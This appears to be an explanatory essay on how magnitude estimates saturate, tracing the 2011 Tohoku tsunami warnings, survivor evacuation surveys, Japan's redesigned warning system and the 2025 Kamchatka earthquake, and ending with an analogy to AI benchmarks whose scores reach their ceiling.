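The agreement between the reading and the forecast was much weaker evidence than it seemed. Bayes' rule describes how far a reading should change the odds between two possibilities:

new odds = old odds × P(Mj near 7.9 if the true magnitude is 7.9) / P(Mj near 7.9 if it is 9.0).

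Because Mj levels off, an early value near 8 is likely in both cases, so the fraction is not far above one. The reading therefore changed the agency's initial beliefs little, and those beliefs came from the same 400 years of history.

At 14:49 it was still reasonable to think the magnitude was more likely to be 7.9 than 9. Earthquakes of about magnitude 8 are so much more common than those of magnitude 9 that perhaps only a few in a hundred readings near 8 would come from a magnitude 9. But a warning system has to allow for that chance, because the tsunami could be several times higher. The 2011 procedure produced a single tsunami height, with no allowance for a larger earthquake.

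The shaking was some evidence that the earthquake was larger than 7.9. Japan measures the intensity of shaking at more than 4,000 places, and a summary is available within minutes. Katsumata and colleagues found that strong shaking covered an area about 700 km long, compared with 300 km for the 2003 Tokachi earthquake. Strong motion also lasted more than 80 seconds, the longest of any large earthquake in or around Japan. Ando and colleagues interviewed 150 survivors, and 97% said the shaking was the strongest and longest they had ever felt.

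### The second saturation: clipped seismometers

The agency also calculates moment magnitude (Mw) from the recordings of broadband seismometers, which capture waves with periods well beyond several tens of seconds. This calculation takes about fifteen minutes, including ten minutes to collect the data, and should have exposed the error.

On 11 March the shaking exceeded the range of most of the broadband seismometers in Japan, which were there to record the long waves, and their records clipped. This was instrument saturation, whereas the problem with Mj was scale saturation. The accelerometers evidently stayed on scale, since later tests with their records worked, but the routine calculation discarded the long waves they had recorded.

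The two failures also looked different to the people on duty, who saw a plausible but wrong value for Mj and no value for Mw. Nobody could mistake the missing value for a small earthquake, but it left 7.9 as the only magnitude available. Without the clipping, the agency might have made a correction at about 15:01, some 13 minutes before the buoy led to one.

The Japan Meteorological Agency eventually calculated an Mw of 8.8 from overseas seismometers, which were far enough away to stay on scale. The agency says it had this result at around 15:40 but postponed publication until 17:48 because updating the warnings came first. Ozaki, who worked for the agency, gives the time of the result as 17:30. Perhaps staff got an initial result at around 15:40 and settled on it at 17:30. Both times are after the 15:30 upgrade and the first large waves, and the agency didn't use the magnitude to revise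 the warnings.

### The magnitude from Matsushiro, and other unused data

The agency's Matsushiro observatory had a good estimate much earlier. Segawa reported in the Asahi Shimbun article *Correct magnitude of March 11 quake not used in tsunami warnings* that the observatory calculated 8.9 seven minutes after the earthquake, 9.0 after ten and 9.1 after thirteen. It used its quick method for large earthquakes overseas, which had given 8.8 for the Sumatra earthquake, about 15 minutes after it struck according to Segawa. Matsushiro was calculating magnitudes for Japan only as a trial. An agency official told Segawa that they were "not part of our operation routine", so headquarters could not have used the figure even if it had known of it.

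The word "correct" in the headline relies on hindsight. Segawa writes that the method is prone to large margins of error, so nobody could have known at 14:56 that 9.0 was right. But for 7.9 to be right, Matsushiro would have had to be off by at least a full unit three times in a row. That was enough reason to doubt Mj, though the estimate was not reliable enough to replace it.

Matsushiro's magnitude estimate came too late for the first warning. Upgrading the warning at 14:56 would have given people about 24 minutes before the first of the large waves, compared with six after the actual upgrade at 15:14. It is unclear how many would have heard the upgraded warning, because the power was already out along much of the coast. In June 2011 the Japan Meteorological Agency decided to include Matsushiro's estimates in its evaluations of earthquakes in Japan.

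Two pressure gauges on the sea floor, 46 and 76 km off the coast, gave even more direct evidence. Ando and colleagues report that the outer gauge showed a tsunami of 2 m at 14:55 and 5.2 m at 15:00, and that the data reached the agency in real time. Under Green's law, a wave's height is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the water depth, so a wave becomes six times higher when the water becomes 1,300 times shallower. Ando and colleagues multiplied the readings by six to estimate heights of about 12 and 30 m at the shore. The readings were available around 20 minutes before the waves arrived there.

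The Japan Meteorological Agency had no established procedure for updating warnings from these gauges and treated them as a secondary source. It authorised their use a year later, when it considered the technical problems largely solved. Japan's mapping agency also received real-time GPS positions from stations on land, and Ando and colleagues argue that these would have shown an earthquake much larger than 7.9. However, the mapping agency had not yet begun to process them for this purpose, and by law only the Japan Meteorological Agency can issue tsunami warnings.

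### Tide gauges that failed before the peak

The table of heights includes the words "or higher" because the tsunami disabled the gauges while the water was still rising. It washed some away, and others lost power or their connection. Almost all the tsunami stations on the Pacific coast between Aomori and Ibaraki failed. At a few, including Ofunato, Miyako and Ayukawa, staff later recovered recording media that held slightly more of the wave than the gauges had transmitted, but those records also ended before the peak.

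These heights are censored readings, and the agency marked them as such when it published them. But in the introduction, Ozaki gives 9.3 m as the largest height recorded on a tide gauge since national tsunami warnings began in 1952, without adding that the true height was probably greater.

The agency issued the low forecasts before it lost the gauges, so the loss had little to do with them. But the loss made the next two days harder, because the agency had to rely on the surviving stations to decide when it could safely downgrade or cancel its warnings. It lifted the last of them at 17:58 on 13 March.

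Before the large waves arrived, the agency announced the tsunami heights it was observing, including a first wave of 0.2 m. The measurement was correct, but it was only a lower bound on the tsunami's eventual height. The agency later concluded that such announcements may have led people to expect a small tsunami and to delay or interrupt their evacuation.

### Did the low heights delay evacuation?

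The agency says only that the low heights in its first forecast "may have caused some people to think" that the waves would not top the sea walls. The largest body of evidence on this is *東日本大震災時の地震・津波避難に関する住民アンケート調査* (2012), a survey by Japan's Cabinet Office (内閣府) of 11,400 residents of the three worst-hit prefectures. Respondents could give several reasons for what they did.

| Answer | Share | People who answered |
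|---|---|---|
| Heard the major tsunami warning before the wave came | 61% | 10,819 |
| Heard a forecast height with the warning | 51% | 6,258 |
| Highest forecast they heard: 3 m | 19% | 3,019 |
| Highest forecast they heard: 6 m | 36% | 3,019 |
| Highest forecast they heard: 10 m or more | 26% | 3,019 |
| Thought a wave of the forecast height would not top the wall | 8% | 5,610 |
| Thought it might top the wall | 16% | 5,610 |
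| Fled, partly because the forecast height was high | 15% | 7,471 |
| Did not flee, partly because the forecast height was low | 2.5% | 1,267 |
| Did not flee, partly because the wave that arrived was low | 2.4% | 1,267 |

According to these answers, the forecast played a small part in people's decisions to stay. About 30 people said they stayed partly because the forecast was low, while more than 1,100 said they fled partly because it was high. Those 30 were less than 5% of the people who stayed, even excluding the almost half who were on high ground or away from the water.

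The survey could understate the effect for two reasons. It includes only survivors, so it misses anyone who trusted the low forecast and died because of it. It also covers why people stayed or left, so someone who heard "3 m", tidied the house for twenty minutes and then ran would count as having fled.

A study by Giancarlos Troncoso Parady and colleagues comes closer to measuring delay. As Crist reported for Reuters Health, they analysed a survey of 6,600 residents of Iwate and Miyagi, of whom 68% on average evacuated promptly. The odds of leaving promptly were 30% lower where the sea wall was higher than the most recent forecast, which would reduce a 68% share to about 60%.

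That result compares people in different places and at different times, so other differences between them may explain some of it. It also measures the effect of a wall and a forecast together. One can infer that a first forecast of more than 10 m would have exceeded the height of many of the walls and prompted perhaps eight more people in every hundred in those towns to leave quickly. Nobody has measured how many lives that would have saved.

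Ando and colleagues asked their interviewees more directly. They sorted the answers into categories afterwards, and they stress that 150 people can't represent the whole coast. Of the 103 who did not leave at once, 47 had expected a small tsunami. When 52 people explained why, 27 mentioned the Chilean tsunami of 1960, 22 mentioned repeated earlier warnings, 17 mentioned the breakwaters and only four mentioned that day's warning. The paper's summary nonetheless lists the underestimated warning first among the reasons people stayed in danger, which is more than these answers support. Thirty interviewees said they would have left immediately if the forecast had been 10 to 15 m, but they answered after seeing the tsunami.

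The clearest accounts of people reassured by the forecast are in the Cabinet Office's *東日本大震災時の地震・津波避難に関する集落ヒアリング調査* (2012), which records hearings with about twenty people in each of several coastal communities. One resident said that people who went back down to their houses and died had done so partly because they heard "3 m" and had a 10 m wall. Another knew of people who stayed indoors for the same reason. Both speakers could know only in part what the dead had thought. One survivor, speaking first-hand, had heard 3 m on the radio, trusted the higher sea wall and planned to leave at around five o'clock. Another heard 3 m and then 6 m, and decided to go on hearing the second figure.

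There is less evidence on the effect of the 0.2 m announcement. At the hearings, one person recalled a municipal broadcast of a 60 cm tsunami, and another thought that a radio report of a drop of some tens of centimetres had made the danger seem slight. Of the 1,398 people in the Cabinet Office survey who said they had returned to the flooded area before evening, 6% gave the low height of the wave that arrived as a reason. Some of them may have seen that wave themselves, so the figure does not isolate the effect of the announcement.

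A warning that underestimated the tsunami still seems to have been better than none. In the same survey, 84% of those who heard the major warning fled, compared with 72% of those who did not. A statistical model in *Evacuation Decisions during the Great East Japan Earthquake* also links hearing the warning to a higher chance of leaving, although it explains little of the variation between people. Even a 3 m wave was reason to flee, since a 2 m wave can completely destroy a house, according to Oki, a researcher quoted in Live Science's *Japanese Perception of Risk Lowered by Tsunami*. A year before the disaster, 71% of people surveyed recognised that a tsunami of less than 3 m was dangerous. In April 2011 only 46% did, perhaps because they had just heard about waves several times as high.

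### Other causes of death

Leaving late was dangerous, whatever the reason. In July 2011 officials interviewed 870 evacuees for the Cabinet Office's *平成23年東日本大震災における避難行動等に関する面接調査（住民）分析結果*. Of these, 496 left as soon as the shaking stopped, 267 did something else first, and 94 were still busy when the tsunami closed in. The water caught 49% of the last group and swept away more than half of those it caught, but it caught only 5% of the people who left at once. Those who did something else first mostly went to find relatives or returned home. Those who left at the last moment more often said that past earthquakes had brought no tsunami, or that they hadn't thought of a tsunami.

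Past experience was misleading for reasons unrelated to saturation. In 1960 the water had risen slowly, and some residents remembered being able to outrun it. The agency had issued 15 warnings or alerts in the four years before 2011, and most of the tsunamis were small or negligible. Cyranoski reports that when a tsunami from Chile led to an evacuation warning for 1.68 million people in 2010, only 62,000 sought shelter. By 11 March, when the forecast was too low, people had learned to discount the warnings because earlier forecasts had been too high.

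The sea walls had a similar effect. A tsunami specialist told Cyranoski that people knew the breakwaters would protect them from the two- or three-metre waves that came more than once a decade. *Statistical Analysis of the Effectiveness of Seawalls and Coastal Forests* (Nateghi, Bricker and colleagues, 2016) also raises the possibility that walls give a false sense of security and reduce evacuation.

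Some people left in good time for places that were not safe. Planners had sited many shelters according to the expected earthquake off Miyagi, as Ando explains in a separate presentation, and the waves were two to five times as high as the hazard maps had predicted. Of the evacuees in the Cabinet Office survey, 23% had to move on because the tsunami was approaching their first refuge, and another 12% saw it approach but could not move. Those shelters were too low because planners had relied, years earlier, on the same forecast that made 7.9 look right, and a correct magnitude on the day could not have changed where they were. A survey by the weather company Weathernews (2015) also suggests that the destination mattered. On average, survivors had started to evacuate after 19 minutes and the dead after 21, but three in four survivors had reached a safe place, compared with one in four of the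 dead.

Ando and colleagues found that people aged 65 and over died at four times the rate of younger people. Some older people could not walk to high ground, and relatives and neighbours died trying to help them. Witnesses at the Cabinet Office hearings also described people who drowned in traffic jams, or who had reached safety and then went back for a dog, a blanket or a baby's nappies. In one community, six volunteer firefighters died when they went to carry out a bedridden person.

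## Kamchatka, 2025: a test of tsunami warnings redesigned after 2011

On 7 March 2013, Japan switched to a tsunami warning system that allows for initial magnitude estimates being too low. The largest earthquake since 2011 struck off Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula on 29 July 2025 (30 July in Japan). Warning centres in Hawaii and Japan initially estimated its magnitude at 8.0. Its moment magnitude was about 8.8, which means its seismic moment was roughly 16 times that of a magnitude 8.0 earthquake. Japan's new safeguards did not catch the error because Japan had designed them for earthquakes close to its own coast. The tsunami nevertheless killed nobody on the coasts nearest the fault, partly because Russian officials can apply their rule for raising the alarm with only a rough magnitude.

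### Assuming the largest earthquake

Japan kept its target of issuing a first warning about three minutes after an earthquake. The Japan Meteorological Agency changed what happens within those minutes and soon after them:

1. The agency calculates the JMA magnitude, Mj, as before.
2. It checks whether Mj may be too low. One check calculates Mw from accelerometer records, another uses the amplitude of long-period waves, and a third uses the size of the strongly shaken area.
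3. If Mj may be too low, the agency replaces it with the magnitude of the largest earthquake it considers possible there.
4. The first warning then describes the expected tsunami as "huge" or "high" instead of giving metres.
5. After about 15 minutes the agency updates the warning with Mw and sea-level measurements, and gives heights in metres.

*Tsunami Warning Improvement* (Ozaki, Nagaoka and colleagues) explains that no established method gives a reliable magnitude far above 8 within several minutes. The agency therefore treats a suspect magnitude as a lower bound and plans for the top of the possible range. While the agency was still drafting the plan, Nikaido's *Agency to issue tsunami warnings based on worst-case scenarios* gave the example of an earthquake south of Wakayama first estimated at magnitude 8.0. The agency would assume 8.7, which is 11 times the seismic moment, and issue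 major warnings from the Tokyo region to Okinawa.

The checks only have to show that Mj is wrong, which is easier than measuring the earthquake. Tests on the 2011 records showed that the accelerometer and long-period checks can do this within three minutes. The shaking check is rougher because, as Katsumata and colleagues point out, the pattern of shaking on land can't show where the far edge of an offshore fault lies.

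The assumed maximum is no more reliable than the research behind it. In 2011, using the maximum from the official forecast for north-eastern Japan would hardly have changed the first warning.

The agency also reduced its height classes from eight to five, partly because its estimates were not accurate enough to justify finer ones. It now announces the upper limit of each class to create a sense of urgency.

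| Forecast height | Height announced | Word used if the magnitude is in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10 m | Over 10 m | Huge |
| 5 to 10 m | 10 m | Huge |
| 3 to 5 m | 5 m | Huge |
| 1 to 3 m | 3 m | High |
| 0.2 to 1 m | 1 m | None |

Clipping left the agency without an Mw in 2011, so it installed 80 seismometers that can record long-period waves during very strong shaking. It placed three pressure gauges on the sea floor off the north-east coast and began using other organisations' offshore gauges to update warnings. During a major warning, it now reports early waves of 1 m or less at the coast only as "currently observing", without giving their heights.

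### Measuring the whole rupture sooner

Updating a warning within 15 minutes requires a magnitude that does not level off. Japan and the United States now get one from the W phase, a wave with periods of roughly 100 to 1,000 seconds that arrives between the P and S waves. Such long waves are little affected by cancellation, and they travel through the mantle faster than surface waves travel. In an inversion, a computer calculates the W phase that a trial earthquake would produce, then adjusts the earthquake's size, position and orientation until the result matches the records. In 2011, W-phase inversions outside Japan gave a magnitude close to 9 after about 20 minutes.

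Japan used the method for a local tsunami on 1 January 2024, after the Mj 7.6 Noto Peninsula earthquake. The Japan Meteorological Agency's *National Report Submitted by Japan* records a tsunami warning after two minutes and a major warning after twelve, and attributes the new forecast to a W-phase magnitude. The update met the 15-minute target, but the first wave had reached Toyama three minutes after the earthquake.

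Satellite positioning avoids clipping. A receiver fixed to the ground records its own position, and a large earthquake moves it permanently. In 2011, one place on the Japanese coast moved by more than five metres. More slip on the fault causes more movement, so the magnitude estimate keeps rising with the size of the earthquake. When researchers later replayed the 2011 position data, they obtained magnitudes of 8.7 or more within about five minutes. However, the positions have errors of a few centimetres, so the method needs a large earthquake near the receivers. It also measures slip far offshore poorly.

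Changes in gravity could provide an even earlier signal. An earthquake shifts a huge mass of rock, and the resulting change in gravity, about a ten-billionth of normal gravity, spreads at the speed of light, ahead of the P waves. Seismologists found this signal in records of the 2011 earthquake from stations 1,000 to 2,000 km away and calculated that it could have revealed an earthquake of about magnitude 9 in roughly three minutes. Only the largest earthquakes produce a signal that stands out from the background noise, and the method is still mainly a subject of research.

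Even with these methods, an estimate made while the fault is still breaking will be too low unless it includes a guess about how much more will break.

### The magnitudes of 29 July

The earthquake began at 23:24 UTC, which was 08:24 in Japan and late morning in Kamchatka. In the table below, the Russian entry comes from *The July 29, 2025 Kamchatka Earthquake, MW 8.9* (Chebrov, Matveenko and colleagues, 2026). The entries for the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center in Hawaii come from *PTWC Response as a PTWS TSP* (McCreery), and the Japanese entries come from the Japan Meteorological Agency's *2025年７月30日 ロシア、カムチャツカ半島東方沖の地震* (2025).

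| Time after the start | Agency | Magnitude | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 min | Kamchatka seismologists | Ms 7.0 | Tsunami alarm for Kamchatka and the northern Kuril Islands |
| Almost 10 min | Hawaii | Mw 8.0 | Threat to Russia and Japan, no wave heights yet |
| 12 min | Japan | 8.0, from Hawaii | Advisory |
| 52 min | Hawaii | Mw 8.7, W phase | Forecast for the north-west Pacific |
| 75 min | Japan | 8.7, from Hawaii | Warning |
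| 1 h 43 min | Hawaii | W-phase solution from USGS | Forecast for the whole Pacific |
| 6 h 58 min | Hawaii | Mw 8.8, from USGS | Forecast unchanged |

Japan's advisory forecast waves of up to 1 m, according to AFP's *Japan warns of tsunami waves up to 1m after quake* (2025). The later warning raised the forecast to 3 m, according to the Prime Minister's Office of Japan's *Press Conference by Prime Minister ISHIBA Shigeru Regarding the Tsunami* (2025). Viet Nam News' *Japan Meteorological Agency downgraded all tsunami warnings to advisories* (2025) reports that the warning covered 13 prefectures and that advisories covered 17 more. Eos' *Magnitude 8.8 Earthquake Strikes Western Pacific* lists American warnings for Alaska, Hawaii, Washington, Oregon and northern California.

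A nearly correct magnitude may have been available about half an hour before the revision in Hawaii and almost an hour before Japan's upgrade. Chebrov, in *The Kamchatka Earthquake of 2025, M8.8*, writes that his group received a value of 8.8 from American colleagues 15 to 20 minutes after the earthquake. His times are approximate. He may also have given the final value instead of the early one, since Japan's regional centre was still using an American solution of 8.7 almost two hours after the earthquake.

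Sea-level measurements also suggested a larger earthquake. NOAA reports that the nearest deep-ocean gauge recorded a peak of 0.85 m after about 35 minutes, the second-highest reading ever from its network. The model that best fitted this record assumed a magnitude of 8.7. NOAA produced the analysis as research, not as an official forecast.

### Why the first values were low

The Kamchatka seismologists normally use velocimeters, which measure how fast the ground moves. On 29 July the shaking exceeded the range of these instruments up to 15 degrees (about 1,700 km) from the epicentre. The operators noticed this and switched to accelerometers, although some of those had stopped recording. Instrument saturation therefore left them with fewer data but didn't give them a false magnitude.

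The early Russian Ms of 7.0, based on eight stations, was low mainly for reasons other than saturation. Chebrov attributes the error to making the estimate before the rupture was complete. The fault took 224 seconds to break, and the waves then needed time to reach the stations. The later Russian Ms was 8.2, well below the moment magnitude. About 1.2 units of the original error therefore came from the early estimate and the limited data, and about 0.6 from the saturation of Ms. The direction of the rupture may have contributed to the 1.2 units, because the fault broke towards the south-west, away from Petropavlovsk. Chebrov thinks this helps to explain why the shaking in that city was relatively weak.

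Other magnitudes showed the scale saturation even more clearly. Chebrov and colleagues list three that USGS calculated from the full records:

| Scale | Stations | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Body-wave, mb | 1,147 | 7.0 |
| Surface-wave, Ms | 629 | 8.0 |
| Moment, Mw | 303 | 8.8 |

The mb scale, which had the most stations, gave the lowest value. *Prediction of the Kamchatka July 29, 2025, earthquake* (2026) explains that one version of mb, based on frequencies from 0.8 to 4.5 hertz, gives lower values than Mw once an earthquake's corner frequency drops below that band. For a rupture of 224 seconds, the corner frequency is about 0.0045 hertz, almost 180 times lower than the bottom of the band.

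The reason Hawaii's first value was 8.0 is less clear. The number happens to equal the final Ms, but surface waves could have travelled only about 2,300 km before the centre sent its message. McCreery calls the value an Mw without naming the method. It probably came from P waves, as the first estimate for Sumatra did in 2004.

P waves take about six minutes to reach a station 3,300 km away. Because the rupture lasted 224 seconds, they would still have been arriving there when the message went out. Closer stations received the complete wave in time but were more likely to clip. *Rapid characterization of the 2025 Mw 8.8 Kamchatka, Russia earthquake* (Yin, Allstadt and colleagues, 2026) adds that few records from near the fault were publicly available. The most likely explanation is that the centre measured an incomplete wave. The Pacific Tsunami Warning Center's *Tsunami Message Number 1*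 (2025) also put the earthquake at a depth of 74 km, while the later estimate was 35 km. That error may have affected the magnitude estimate too.

Seismologists later replayed records from 13 accelerometers on Sakhalin and the Kuril Islands as if they were arriving live. The first stable magnitude estimate, after four and a half minutes, was 7.6 ± 1.3, and the final estimate was 8.75 ± 0.2. A warning centre that saw the first estimate would at least have known that a magnitude near 9 was possible.

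### Why Japan's checks did not apply

Japan's agency used Hawaii's magnitude for both the advisory and the warning, so it had no Mj to check. The strongest shaking in Japan reached 2 on a scale that runs to 7, far too weak for a check that looks for a large area of strong shaking.

The agency almost certainly did not use the assumed maximum for the Kamchatka earthquake. It issued an ordinary advisory with a height in metres, even though a magnitude of 8.0 would have raised doubts if the earthquake had been local. The national report mentions the assumed maximum only in its procedure for local tsunamis. For distant earthquakes, the agency determines a magnitude from global records and may use Hawaii's figures. The report adds that the agency forecasts distant tsunamis "in the same manner and criteria" as local ones, which could be read as including the assumed maximum.

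There is a reasonable case for not assuming a worst-case magnitude when an earthquake is distant, because there is usually time for a better measurement before the tsunami arrives. The Kamchatka tsunami allowed less time than usual. AFP reported that the first waves could arrive at 10:00, twenty minutes after the warning. If the agency had assumed a repeat of the magnitude 9.0 earthquake on the same part of the fault in 1952, it could have warned people 63 minutes earlier. The agency called such a large revision relatively rare, according to The Japan Times.

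### A low forecast and a simple alarm

The first magnitude estimate produced a dangerously low forecast for one Russian town. *NWPTAC Responses to the Earthquake originated 29 July 2025* (Nishimae, 2025) compares three forecasts by the regional centre that Japan's agency runs for other countries. The last column gives the outcomes reported by Chebrov and colleagues and by Eos.

| Place | M8.0, database (20 min) | M8.7, database (84 min) | M8.7, new simulation (114 min) | Outcome |
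|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petropavlovsk | 5–10 m | Over 10 m | Over 10 m | Insignificant rise |
| Severo-Kurilsk | 0.3–1 m | 1–3 m | 5–10 m | Over 3 m |

Correcting the magnitude was not enough for Severo-Kurilsk, where the forecast rose again when the centre ran a new simulation with the same magnitude but a better model of the earthquake. The middle of the rupture lay about 280 km south-west of the epicentre, much closer to the town. The Japan Meteorological Agency's *Tsunami Bulletin Number 001* (2025) forecast that the first wave would arrive there at 23:58. The third bulletin moved this to 23:25, the minute of the earthquake, which implies that the simulated sea-floor movement now reached the town. For Petropavlovsk, by contrast, even the lowest forecast was far too high.

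Residents of Severo-Kurilsk did not depend on these forecasts. Kamchatka seismologists had issued an alarm within seven minutes of the start of the earthquake, and residents had time to reach the hills before the water flooded the port. Under the Russian rule, any offshore earthquake with an Ms of at least 7.0 at the Petropavlovsk station counts as a possible tsunami source. Ms still rises steadily with earthquake size at that level, so a great earthquake should pass the threshold even if its measured magnitude is far too low.

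If the first magnitude estimate had been 0.1 lower, at 6.9, the alarm would have depended on the operators' judgement or on the estimate of about 8 that they had five minutes later. Chebrov names other dangers that didn't lead to deaths, including the region's small number of strong-motion stations and the lack of a warning system at a popular tourist beach near Petropavlovsk. The tsunami happened to be unusually low there. Further south it reached 18 m in one uninhabited bay, according to the National Weather Service's *29 July 2025, Mw 8.8, Kamchatka Peninsula, Russia Tsunami*.

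### The cost of warning too much

The waves were much smaller across the ocean. The National Weather Service lists 1.74 m in Hawaii, 1.13 m in California and 1.12 m in Chile, where officials evacuated about 1.4 million people. Japan's agency reported a highest wave of 1.4 m, at Kuji. Japan had told over two million people to evacuate, according to the Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2025). The warnings lasted 11 hours, and the agency lifted the last advisories almost 32 hours after issuing the first.

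The only death in Japan happened during the evacuation. The Nation's *Tsunamis observed in Japan after Kamchatka Quake* reports that a 58-year-old woman's car fell from a cliff in Kumano half an hour after the warning. She had just told her family to move to higher ground. Twelve other people in Japan were injured.

The warning used a nearly correct magnitude, so these harms did not come from assuming the largest possible earthquake. The 3 m figure came partly from another 2013 change, the decision to announce the upper limit of each forecast class. The 1.4 m tsunami at Kuji was within the 1 to 3 m class but less than half the announced height.

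Assuming the maximum would produce more exaggerated warnings. Suppose that 30 of every 1,000 readings near 8 come from an earthquake of magnitude 9, and that the checks catch nine in ten of these and wrongly flag one in ten of the others. They would flag 27 of the magnitude 9 earthquakes and 97 smaller ones, so nearly four in five "huge" warnings would be too high. Without any checks, 97 in 100 would be too high. An exaggerated warning may still be necessary, because people near a magnitude 8 earthquake may need to leave the shore.

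The main objection is that people who evacuate for small waves may stay put next time. The best evidence for this is still the weak response in Japan to the warnings of 2010 and 2011.

The response in 2025 shows little sign of such fatigue. The Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group thinks that memories of 2011 made people in Japan act with some haste. In Kamchatka, a magnitude 7.4 earthquake had led to international threat messages only nine days earlier, according to the International Tsunami Information Center's *PTWS Post-event Brief* (2025), but the people of Severo-Kurilsk still left. This is weak evidence against fatigue, since those messages went to governments rather than residents, and the violent shaking on 29 July was itself a warning.

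It is still unknown whether the evacuations of July 2025 have made people slower to leave. Japan issued another advisory in June 2026, after an earthquake in the Philippines. Jiji Press' *Tsunami Advisory Issued for Japan's Pacific Coast* gives a forecast of waves up to 1 m, and Weathernews (2026) recorded up to 0.3 m. But an advisory only tells people to leave the water and the shore, so this one didn't test whether they would still evacuate their homes.

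A low first warning is hard to correct. Nikaido cites a survey in which 63% of evacuees in Iwate and 74% in Miyagi did not know in 2011 that the forecasts had gone up. Williamson (2025) writes that even small waves from a distant earthquake can be dangerous.

Japanese tsunami researchers also disagreed about leaving out wave heights. Cyranoski's *Japan's Tsunami Warning System Drops Wave-Height Estimates* reports that Fumihiko Imamura supports doing so for the largest earthquakes because it avoids figures that are too low. Koji Fujima objects that the word "huge" doesn't help people judge whether a wave will top their sea wall or where they should go. He would rather issue the warning three minutes after the seismic measurements are complete, and tell the nearest coasts in advance that the warning will come too late for them. For a rupture as long as Kamchatka's, the first warning would come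 after almost seven minutes, about as long as the Russian alarm took.

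## AI benchmarks whose scores reach the top

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score AI models. Once the best models complete nearly every task, the score has almost no room to rise, however capable the next models are. Seismologists can get a better magnitude by waiting a few more minutes, but waiting doesn't solve this problem for a benchmark. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in 2026, reports scores of 98% on the hardest level of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how models cope with unfamiliar environments, and 100% on ExploitBench. OpenAI describes these tests as saturated, or the scores as the most the tests can measure.

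A model that scores at the top of a benchmark may be far more capable than the test can measure. It may also be less capable than its score suggests, if it saw the questions during training or if the test is unlike the work people want done.

### Where the ceiling lies

On a typical benchmark, a program compares the model's answers with an answer key, and the score is the share that match. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) notes that errors in the key can make scores level off below 100%. If ten of the 500 answers in a key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 98%. Many tests also have a floor above zero, since random guessing gives 25% on questions with four options.

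Coding benchmarks test a model's program with automatic checks, which can also be faulty. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's finding that many of the tasks that models often failed on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified had checks that rejected working solutions.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks and collects results from others, began auditing benchmarks in autumn 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report four new verdicts that October. One benchmark passed and three were judged flawed. Four others had too little documentation for a verdict.

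Errors in a benchmark's answer key can help show that a model has seen the answers. A model matches a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake as the key's author, guesses luckily or has seen the key. If auditors find that 2% of the key is wrong and a model still scores 99.5%, it has probably seen some of the answers.

### What the last few points are worth

Item response theory, a statistical method developed for human exams, separates the ability of whoever takes a test from the difficulty of its questions. In its simplest form, the chance P of a correct answer depends only on ability θ minus difficulty b:

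P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b))).

When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. Turning the formula round gives the ability that a score implies:

θ − b = ln(P / (1 − P)).

The unit is the logit. The table applies the formula to a test of 500 equally difficult questions. It also gives the sampling error, since any 500 questions are only a sample of those the test could have included. The error in points is the square root of P(1 − P)/500.

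| Score | Ability above difficulty (logits) | Sampling error (points) | Sampling error (logits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 2.2 | 0.09 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 1.9 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.3 | 0.15 |
| 97% | 3.48 | 0.8 | 0.26 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.4 | 0.45 |

A rise in benchmark score from 50% to 75% takes 1.10 logits of ability, and a rise from 97% to 99% takes 1.12. Each roughly triples the odds of a correct answer, the first from 1:1 to 3:1 and the second from about 32:1 to 99:1. A reader who compares percentage points would think the first gain was more than twelve times as large.

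The sampling error shrinks in points near the top, which makes high scores look precise. But each point there stands for so much ability that the error in logits triples between 50% and 97%. Two models at 50% and 75% are 8.5 standard errors apart. Two models at 97% and 99% are only 2.3 apart, barely enough to tell them apart with confidence. Separating the second pair as clearly as the first would take about 7,000 questions. (Comparing the two models question by question helps somewhat, because both face the same ones.)

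A perfect score gives no estimate of ability, because the formula returns infinity. If a model answers all 500 questions correctly, one can say with 95% confidence that its success rate on such questions is at least 99.4%, which puts its ability at least 5.1 logits above their difficulty. The score is censored because it sets no upper limit on ability.

Errors in the answer key make the compression worse. If 2% of the key's answers are wrong, models that would have scored 97% and 99% score about 95.1% and 97.0%. Anyone who assumes the ceiling is 100% would calculate a gain of 0.53 logits, less than half the true gain.

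Real benchmarks mix easy and hard questions, so scores level off more slowly, but fewer and fewer questions still measure improvement. Suppose 450 of the 500 questions have a difficulty of 0 and 50 have a difficulty of 4. As a model's ability grows from 4 to 5, its score rises from 93.4% to 96.7%, and the 50 hard questions account for about 70% of the rise. If some of those 50 are the questions with faulty answer keys, little of the test still measures ability.

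All this is scale saturation, as with the surface-wave magnitude of the Chile earthquake.

### How many benchmarks have saturated

To measure how common this is, Akhtar and colleagues define a benchmark as saturated when it can no longer reliably distinguish between the best models. The top models' scores must be statistically alike and close to the benchmark's ceiling. If the scores are alike but not close to the ceiling, Akhtar and colleagues call the benchmark stagnated. Five models stuck at 30%, for example, may be held back by a shared weakness or a noisy test, and a better kind of model could spread the scores out again. The definition does not mention human performance, because a test can still rank models that have surpassed it.

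Their index uses the scores of the five best models, from s₁ down to s₅. For each score s they calculate a standard error,

SE(s) = √(s(1 − s) / √n),

where n is the number of questions. They then combine the errors of the best and fifth-best scores and compare the result with the gap between those scores:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √(SE(s₁)² + SE(s₅)²)

index = exp(−R²).

The index is 1 when the five models tie and falls towards 0 as their scores spread out. A value of 0.7 or more counts as high saturation, and 0.9 or more as very high.

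The index's standard error divides by √n, whereas the usual one divides by n. Akhtar and colleagues made this change to keep a few very large benchmarks from dominating the results. If the best model scores 97% on a 500-question test and the fifth-best scores 94%, their formula treats the test as having only 22 questions and gives an index of 0.79, which counts as high saturation. With the usual standard error, the index is 0.005, which falls in their lowest class. When they repeated the analysis with the usual error, the benchmarks kept nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% stayed in the same class. The index is therefore better for ranking benchmarks than for counting how many have saturated.

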